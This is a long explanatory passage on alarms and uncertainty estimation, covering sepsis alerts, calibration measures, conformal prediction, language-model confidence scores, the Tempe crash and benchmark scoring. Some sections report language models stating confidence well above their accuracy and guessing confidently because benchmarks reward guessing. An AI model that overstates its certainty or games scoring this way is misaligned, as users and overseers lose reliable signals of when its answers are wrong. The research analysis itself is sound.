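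Adding levels to an alarm has often improved decisions in laboratory studies. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, describe earlier research in which three-level alarms reduced some of the problems of binary ones and made operators' decisions more accurate. But Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots did no better with three levels than with two. The advantage may also disappear when checking an alert takes more effort. Extra levels may also add little if operators treat neighbouring ones alike.

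Signal detection theory suggests that replacing a binary alarm with a graded one can improve sensitivity only modestly. If a person and an alarm each have a d′ of 1, a binary alarm allows a combined d′ of about 1.3, and an alarm that passed on its full measurement would allow √2, or about 1.41. A graded alarm falls between the two. Its larger benefit may be that it helps operators spend their limited checking time on the alerts that need it.

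### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals use machine-learning alerts to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and needs prompt treatment. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a 2021 validation in 38,455 hospitalisations, in which the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

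Epic introduced a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own patients. By August 2025, according to the company, 731 hospitals were using it. Both versions calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Researchers published three large evaluations of the new version in 2026:

- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four health systems that were using locally trained versions.
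- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores.
- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did the same at three Boston-area hospitals with Epic's general version.

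| Evaluation | Hospital visits | Alert threshold | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 2021 | 38,455 | – | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 14 to 37 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 9 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new sepsis model is clearly better. Wong and colleagues set both versions to catch 60 per cent of cases in the same hospitals. Between 7 and 14 per cent of the visits flagged by the old version were true cases, about half the share for the new version. The remaining false alarms occur largely because only about 3 per cent of these visits involved sepsis. That percentage also depends on how sepsis is defined. When Dutta and colleagues used a definition that only 1.2 per cent of visits met, the share of true alerts fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

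The table also overstates the model's performance, because it counts each visit once, while staff may receive many alerts about the same patient. Tuttle and colleagues also checked every hour whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. By that measure only 4 per cent of alerts were true, which means 24 false alerts for each true one instead of 6. The chance that the model scored a patient with sepsis above one without was lower too, at 62 per cent instead of 86, where guessing would give 50.

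Wong and colleagues found that muting further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first greatly reduced the number of alerts but left most of them false. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, muting lowered the ranking figure to 53 per cent, close to chance. They think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which mutes the alert they need. Suppressing repeated alerts in a cockpit can hide a new fault in the same way.

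The absence of an alert can mislead hospital staff too. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a reliable score. These patients made up 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If the screen shows only that there is no alert, staff cannot tell these patients from those the model has assessed as low-risk.

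Whether six or even 24 false alerts for each true one are too many depends on what staff must do in response. By the cost rule, six are acceptable on average if a true alert prevents more than six times the harm that a false one causes. A brief check by a nurse could easily meet that standard, but giving antibiotics based on the alert alone is harder to justify. A true alert also helps only if it comes before staff have recognised the illness. In the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, the median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours, which leaves time to act. At Mass General Brigham, however, the model ranked patients noticeably less well when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactic acid test, an early sign that they suspected sepsis.

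None of the three evaluations measured whether the alerts saved lives. The best evidence of benefit comes from a different system, TREWS, which researchers studied in 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. But the researchers did not randomize response times, as *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* points out, so clinicians may have responded faster to patients who were easier to save.

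Hospitals cannot apply the cost rule directly to Epic's score, because the score is not a patient's probability of developing sepsis. To catch 60 per cent of cases, one health system in Wong and colleagues' study needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts, so it first has to find out from its own records how often patients with a given score develop sepsis.

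## How a learned system estimates its own confidence

A hospital that checks how often patients with a given Epic score develop sepsis is measuring part of the score's calibration. A learned system's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own output being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(output is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

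Of all the outputs with a confidence of 80 per cent, for example, 80 per cent should be right.

### Measuring calibration

No finite test can check this condition at every value of p. Researchers instead sort outputs into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its outputs that are right. If a system gives 100 outputs a confidence of 90 per cent and 75 of them are right, the gap is 15 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

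ECE = Σ (n(bin) / n) × |accuracy(bin) − confidence(bin)|

Suppose the same system gives another 300 outputs a confidence of 60 per cent, and 195 of them (65 per cent) are right. The gap in this bin is 5 points, so the ECE is ¼ × 15 + ¾ × 5 = 7.5 points. But average confidence and accuracy over all 400 outputs are both 67.5 per cent, because overconfidence in one bin cancels underconfidence in the other. Comparing only the averages would miss both gaps.

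A score can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If the system had given all 400 outputs a confidence of 67.5 per cent, its ECE would be zero, but an operator could not tell which outputs to check. Researchers therefore also report how well confidence ranks outputs, usually with AUROC, the ranking measure used in the sepsis evaluations. Here it is the chance that a right output has a higher confidence than a wrong one, and guessing would give 50 per cent. A third measure, the Brier score, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. The score reflects calibration, ranking and accuracy together, and lower is better.

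### Noise in the world and gaps in knowledge

Even a perfectly trained system can have good reason to be uncertain. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and no model given only the records can tell them apart. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example when a car's training data contained too few pictures of an unusual animal. According to *JUCAL* (2026), more examples of the same kind should reduce epistemic uncertainty but cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

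A new kind of measurement, such as a blood test that separates the two patients, can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. But *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) points out that an added measurement can also increase epistemic uncertainty, because the same training data are spread over more possible combinations of values. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent doubts about whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be cleanly separated in large models.

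The distinction matters for alerts because it affects what a person can contribute. A driver may recognise the animal at once, but a doctor who reads the same records as the model would have to order another test.

### Rescaling a classifier's probabilities

Many learned systems are classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. The network computes a raw score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest of these is the usual measure of confidence. Temperature scaling adjusts it by dividing every raw score by the same number T:

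p(label k) = exp(z(k) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

where the sum runs over all labels j. With three labels and raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, the top label has a probability of 84 per cent at T = 1 and 63 per cent at T = 2. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Engineers choose T after training, using labelled examples that the network has not seen, and keep the value that makes the correct labels most probable.

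Guo and colleagues tested this on a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, and its ECE fell from 16.5 per cent to 1.3 per cent. A more flexible correction, with thousands of adjustable numbers instead of one, fitted the held-out examples too closely and raised the ECE to 25.5 per cent. Guo and colleagues suggest that large networks become overconfident because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence.

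Temperature scaling assumes that the cases it is applied to resemble the held-out examples. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift. A single T also cannot correct a network that is overconfident about night-time images and underconfident about daytime ones.

### Ensembles and scores for unfamiliar inputs

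To build an ensemble, engineers train several copies of a model from different random starting values and give each copy the same input. The average of their probabilities serves as the confidence, and the spread between them gives a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty:

disagreement = H(average probabilities) − average of H(each copy's probabilities)

H is entropy, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally probable. Suppose ten copies each assign probabilities to "pedestrian" and "cyclist". If every copy gives each label 50 per cent, the disagreement is zero, which suggests that the image is ambiguous. If five copies give "pedestrian" 100 per cent and the other five give "cyclist" 100 per cent, the average for each label is still 50 per cent, but the disagreement is at its maximum because the training data did not determine which label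 is right.

Running ten copies takes about ten times the computing power. Copies that learned from the same incomplete data can also agree on a wrong answer, as the two frozen vanes did on the XL Airways A320.

Software can also measure how much an input differs from the training data. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs must divide 100 per cent between them even when given a picture of a lorry, so its probabilities may look normal. But the software can calculate the distance between the network's internal representation of the picture and those of the nearest training examples. Engineers might set the alert threshold at a distance that 5 per cent of familiar inputs exceed.

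The resulting score measures how unfamiliar an input is, not the probability of an error, since a system can handle an unusual input correctly and get a familiar one wrong. The method fails if the network represents a new object in nearly the same way as a known one, because the distance is then small.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the 1990s, produces a set of labels instead of a single confidence figure. It works with almost any existing model. If the user chooses an acceptable miss rate α of 10 per cent, the set must contain the right label at least 90 per cent of the time.

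The method needs n labelled cases that the model did not train on. For each, it calculates a score that is high when the model fits the right label badly, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. It sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 cases and α = 10 per cent, this is the 900th score, q. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than q (*Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, 2024). If q is 0.7, the set includes each label with a probability of at least 30 per cent. An image that the model rates as 60 per cent pedestrian, 35 per cent cyclist and 5 per cent road sign gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}.

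The coverage guarantee is

P(right label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest k with a probability of at least k/(n + 1). The model's own probabilities need not be calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

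Exchangeability fails when conditions change, for example if all the labelled cases come from summer and the car is now driving in snow. Even when it holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 10 per cent of trips are at night, a system could cover the right label 95 per cent of the time by day and only 45 per cent at night and still reach 90 per cent overall. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee coverage for each input only by including every possible label.

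*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible labels, to decide when a classifier should decline to answer. A simple rule is to act when the set contains one label and otherwise pass the case to a person. But the guarantee that 90 per cent of sets include the right label applies to all cases together, not to the single-label cases alone. Suppose 40 of 100 sets have several labels and all 40 include the right one, while 50 of the 60 single-label sets are right. Then 90 of the 100 sets include the right label, but the system is right in only 83 per cent of the cases where it acts.

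### Token probabilities in language models

A language model writes an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. A common confidence score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which prevents long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. But the score mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about wording. If the question is what France's capital is, the model divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", even though they are the same answer.

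The score also depends heavily on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt. The average token score was 15 per cent after the bare question and 73 per cent after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. The token score's AUROC rose from 57 to 76 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the models' stated confidence in the same answers. The prompt therefore affected whether token probabilities or stated confidence looked better, and the ECE comparison reversed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

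A variant called P(True) prompts the model with its own answer and a question about whether that answer is true, then uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence estimate. This partly avoids the problem with wording. Both methods need token probabilities, which companies often withhold for their commercial models.

### Confidence stated in words

A user can ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its reply, so the number need not reflect the token probabilities or the actual error rate.

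Recent tests of models' confidence cover very different tasks. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. In one set, the model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have already reached, then gives the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years. Life tables supply the true probability. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audits newer models that answer questions as agents. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis and, before trying each one, estimate its chance of settling it.

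| Study | Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Right or solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models | All six question sets | 88% | 79% |
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models | Age at death, to within one year | 34% | 10% |
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | GPT-5.6-sol | Questions answered as an agent | about 98% | about 82% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

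Confidence exceeds accuracy in every row, and the gap is largest on the hardest tasks. Michael and colleagues found that models were underconfident on easy questions. Both patterns occur if stated confidence changes too little with difficulty, staying too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A model's average gap therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a test with enough easy ones can hide serious overconfidence on the rest.

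Not all models are overconfident. On the life-expectancy questions, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 3.7 points, against 15 for the six ordinary chat models. In the 2026 audit, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the "clean" condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100 per cent, so its stated confidence was of little use for telling sound answers from doubtful ones.

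The conjectures are an extreme case, partly because of how the model selected them. It listed only problems that it gave at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. If a forecaster's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, this rule will keep many of the problems it overrated. The model's estimates still helped distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 71 per cent. It solved 2 of the 42 problems it rated at 50 to 59 per cent and 3 of the 8 it rated at 80 to 89 per cent.

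ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Random guessing with an honest confidence of 25 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Larger models in the same family and release generally did better, but newer models did not always beat older ones.

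One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 despite answering only 70.5 per cent correctly. Giving every answer a confidence of 70.5 per cent would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's estimates must have separated right answers from wrong ones well. One person is too few to show how people compare with these models.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If eight of ten answers agree, the agreement score is 80 per cent. This works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but scoring free text requires recognising when differently worded answers mean the same thing.

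Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. They generated ten answers to each question and used a second language model to check whether each of two answers implied the other, given the question. If so, both went into the same group. They then calculated the entropy of the groups:

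semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

In the simplest version, P(group) is the share of answers in that group. The entropy is 0 if ten answers all have the same meaning, and about 1.03 if they split by meaning into groups of five, three and two. Asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes another, which raised the entropy. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method had an AUROC of 79 per cent, compared with 70 for P(True) and 69 for entropy that treated each wording as a different answer.

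The method detects answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. But if the model has learned a common misconception from its training data, all ten answers may repeat it, which would make the entropy zero.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers can also be well calibrated without special training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 tests in which models answered each question 50 times. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. The researchers argue that prediction training encourages this, because a model that assigns 70 per cent probability to answers that are right only 60 per cent of the time could reduce its training loss by lowering that probability.

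This argument does not cover models trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, and many of these models were overconfident. It also fails when a model reasons step by step, because the model cannot predict the probability of its final answer before working it out. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right even though many attempts ended in a different one. Most people use models with both further training and step-by-step reasoning, so they cannot assume that an answer given in 80 per cent of attempts has an 80 per cent chance of being right.

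Agreement can still help rank answers, especially when combined with stated confidence. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. Their combined score is the simple average of the agreement score and the average stated confidence of the answers in the majority.

| AUROC | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
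|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 answer | 71% | 74% | 69% |
| Stated confidence, 8 answers | 81% | 78% | 73% |
| Agreement, 8 answers | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| Combined, 2 answers | 84% | 80% | 75% |
| Combined, 8 answers | 88% | 82% | 77% |

The combined score did better with two answers than either score alone did with eight. This makes the method more practical, since each extra answer requires the model to reason through the whole problem again. Even the best result for the humanities leaves a 23 per cent chance that a wrong answer ranks above a right one.

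### Probes that read internal activations

While a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer is right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the simplest form:

P(answer is right) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are values fitted to labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A probe needs access to the model's internals but adds very little computation.

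Probes can work even before the model starts to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of six open models just after each model had read a trivia question. The probes also predicted whether the models would correctly answer questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, and were more accurate than the models' stated confidence. As few as 160 training examples gave good results. But on school mathematics problems the probes were close to chance, however many trivia questions they were trained on. A probe that works for facts may therefore give no useful alert when the task changes to calculation.

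Such failures can happen because a probe learns shortcuts, such as a link between answer length and correctness that exists only in its training data. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove these shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was correct. Every answer appeared equally often with each word, so answer length could not predict whether the word was correct.

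On two new sets of questions, these probes did better than conventional ones in five of six comparisons, but their AUROC ranged only from 57 to 74 per cent. The three models were small, with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The two kinds of probe also read activations at different points in the text, so the labelling may not explain the whole improvement. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains probes to estimate semantic entropy, which avoids generating several answers to each question.

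### From a score to an alert

A system can use any of these scores to decide when to defer. It acts when its confidence is at or above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or declines to answer. If the confidence is calibrated, designers can use the cost rule for alerts to set the threshold.

Engineers test what deferral would achieve by using past cases with known answers. They rank the cases by the system's confidence, remove the 10 per cent with the lowest confidence, calculate the error rate among the rest, and repeat this for other percentages. This gives a curve of error rate against the share of cases passed to people. The table gives invented figures for a system that makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases.

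| Cases passed to people | Errors among them | Error rate of the rest | Error rate of the rest with a random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 40 | 6.7% | 10% |
| 20% | 60 | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 90 | 2% | 10% |

A perfect confidence score would bring the error rate to zero after the system passed 10 per cent of cases to people. The error-rate curve covers only the cases the system keeps. People also make mistakes, and the cases they receive may be unusually hard.

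The shape of the curve depends only on how well the score ranks cases, so subtracting 20 points from every confidence figure would not change it. Calibration determines where a chosen threshold falls on the curve. An operator who asked to see every GPT-5.6-sol answer with a stated confidence below 90 per cent would receive almost none, although about 18 per cent of its answers were wrong. The operator could use past cases to find a better threshold, but only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones well enough.

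For ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, keeping only the 17 conjectures with an estimate of at least 75 per cent removes 80 per cent of the list and lowers the failure rate from 90 per cent to 76 per cent. The filter helps a mathematician decide which problems to try first, but a 76 per cent failure rate is far too high for anyone who needs to rely on the result.

The better of two confidence measures may depend on how many cases people can handle, because one can do better when few answers are rejected and the other when more are. Farquhar and colleagues checked 150 claims in biographies written by GPT-4. The remaining claims were more accurate with semantic entropy until 20 per cent had been rejected, after which P(True) was slightly better. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar conflict between measures on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement correlated best with correctness,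 but stated confidence had the lower error when averaged across rejection rates. The sample was too small to show which measure was better, and no score was reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding when the model should decline to answer.

Developers also change how often a model declines to answer. The AI company Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. Counting only right answers would show an improvement, even though anyone checking for wrong answers would have more to find.

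Engineers can fix either the threshold or the share of cases that people receive. With a fixed threshold, a single event can flood the staff with cases, as in the San Francisco blackout. With a fixed share, the staff's workload grows only in proportion to the total number of cases, but the system acts on cases it would normally have passed on, and its error rate rises without any increase in alerts.

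## Why a learned system may not know that it is wrong

A confidence threshold catches an error only if the system gave the wrong output a low score. If the score is normal, the system treats the output as correct and cannot alert the operator. Rule-based systems also make undetected errors like this, but there is an argument that learned systems are especially prone to them.

### The argument step by step

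1. To announce an error, a system must be able to measure something that differs between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong.
2. In avionics, engineers supply that difference from outside the calculation, with a second sensor or a written limit on what a healthy sensor can do.
3. A learned system often has no separate reference once it is in use. People supplied the right labels for its training and test examples, but nobody supplies them for new cases.
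4. The system computes its confidence from the same features as its output, so a feature that misleads the output tends to mislead the confidence too.

It follows that some errors will look normal in everything the system measures, and that no threshold will catch them.

The need for a measurable difference is a matter of logic. Let s stand for everything the system can measure about a case. If

P(s | output is wrong) = P(s | output is right)

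then any alert based on s sounds equally often for right and wrong outputs, and its sensitivity (d′) is zero. Further computing doesn't help, because any score calculated from s has the same problem.

Suppose a network has learned to treat a large, bright, even area above the road as sky. A white lorry crossing the road produces the same feature. The network labels the lorry as sky with high confidence because the feature is strong.

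The two claims about learned systems are weaker because both have exceptions. A car may carry radar as well as cameras, and a network may contain information that its output does not use. The argument therefore shows that undetected errors can occur, but only experiments can show how common they are.

### Calibrated on average, wrong on the rare cases

Good calibration does not rule out this problem. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gives every output a confidence of 95 per cent.

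| Cases | Number | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 95% | 9,408 (96%) | 392 |
| Rare | 200 | 95% | 92 (46%) | 108 |
| All | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 (95%) | 500 |

The system is perfectly calibrated overall, with an expected calibration error of zero. On the rare cases, however, it is wrong more often than right, and its confidence is 49 points too high. These make up 2 per cent of all cases but 22 per cent of the errors. An operator who asks to see every output with a confidence below 90 per cent would see none of these rare cases.

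Engineers can find the gap by testing the rare cases separately, but they first have to think of those cases and collect examples. Describing a street scene with only ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark or whether someone is crossing away from a junction, gives 1,024 combinations. A test of 10,000 scenes would contain fewer than ten examples of each combination on average, and some combinations would not appear at all.

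### What no method can guarantee

Conformal prediction guarantees only on average that its set of labels includes the right one, but a patient would want that guarantee for their own case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that no method can promise this exactly for each individual without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) traces the result back to 2005 and describes later work that had less ambitious goals but met similar difficulties.

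With a miss rate of 10 per cent, the method needs at least nine labelled cases before it can leave any label out of the set. With eight, the formula requires a ninth score, which does not exist, so the set has to include every label. Engineers can give a separate guarantee for night-time scenes if they have at least nine labelled ones. For a scene that has never occurred before, they have no labelled cases, and only the full list of labels is certain to include the right one. To narrow the list, they have to assume that similar scenes have similar answers, which may not hold for an unusual scene.

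Software that flags unfamiliar inputs has a related difficulty because it must learn to recognise them from familiar inputs alone. If the training pictures show only cars, cyclists and people on foot, a strict detector might reject a pedestrian in an odd coat, while a lenient one might accept a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist. Both detectors fit the training pictures, so those pictures can't be used to tell which is better. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that in some settings no method can learn the task. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and that detection is not always learnable even if they don't.

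Calibration and conformal guarantees no longer hold under distribution shift, and the system may give no warning that the shift has happened. If the rare cases in the example rise from 2 to 20 per cent of the total, accuracy falls to 86 per cent, but the unchanged system still reports 95 per cent confidence. To warn of the shift, it would have to detect that more of its inputs are unfamiliar, which it cannot always do.

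These results limit the guarantees a method can provide across every possible kind of data. Detectors may still work well on the data they usually receive, and Fang also gives conditions, some of them realistic, under which detection is learnable.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software recorded.

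| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and other | Changes between the next lane and not moving | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
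| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, holds back braking, gives no alert |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors worked, and the system reported no failure. It detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. It discarded those positions each time the object's class changed. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. As a result, it did not predict that Herzberg, who was walking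 steadily across the road, would enter the car's lane.

About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. So the car could alert her to a condition that its engineers had listed in advance, but it had no alert for a wrong classification.

However, the changing classifications were evidence of an error, because a real object does not turn from a vehicle into something else and back several times in a second. The software could have responded to these changes by alerting the operator or slowing down. Such an alert would have been less useful if the software also often reclassified harmless objects, but the NTSB gives no figure for how often it did.

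The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber's engineers had programmed it to hold back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. This is a reason to delay braking, but not to delay alerting the operator, who was supposed to deal with the emergency. When the second was over, the software calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, so it sounded the alert and planned only a gentle slowdown.

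An alert at 1.2 seconds would probably have come too late, because the operator had needed three seconds to respond to the earlier one. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

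Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Engineers can correct this kind of error once they know about it, but testing the new version on the same crash provides little evidence about errors they have not yet found.

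### When guessing pays

A language model may have a usable estimate of its own uncertainty and still answer confidently if its training rewarded guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains separately why false statements arise and why they persist through later training.

They arise partly because a model learns some facts from very little evidence. If a person's birthday appears once in the training text, no pattern distinguishes the true date from the other 364. The researchers relate this to a simpler task, in which a classifier sorts a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors:

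share of false statements generated ≳ 2 × share of statements misclassified

The relation is approximate and applies to a calibrated base model, one that has only learned to predict text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, such a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing never scores worse than declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training on human ratings, which can reward confident answers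 whether or not they are right.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score of an answer is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table applies this to a model that is 60 per cent sure.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
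| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main benchmarks and stating them in each question. Their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), describes how scoring by accuracy can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

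The follow-up also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether the answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not. The right-hand columns give the average score when the question stated a penalty of 1 point for errors, in the equivalent form of half credit for declining.

| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check | Penalised score without the check | Penalised score with the check |
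|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

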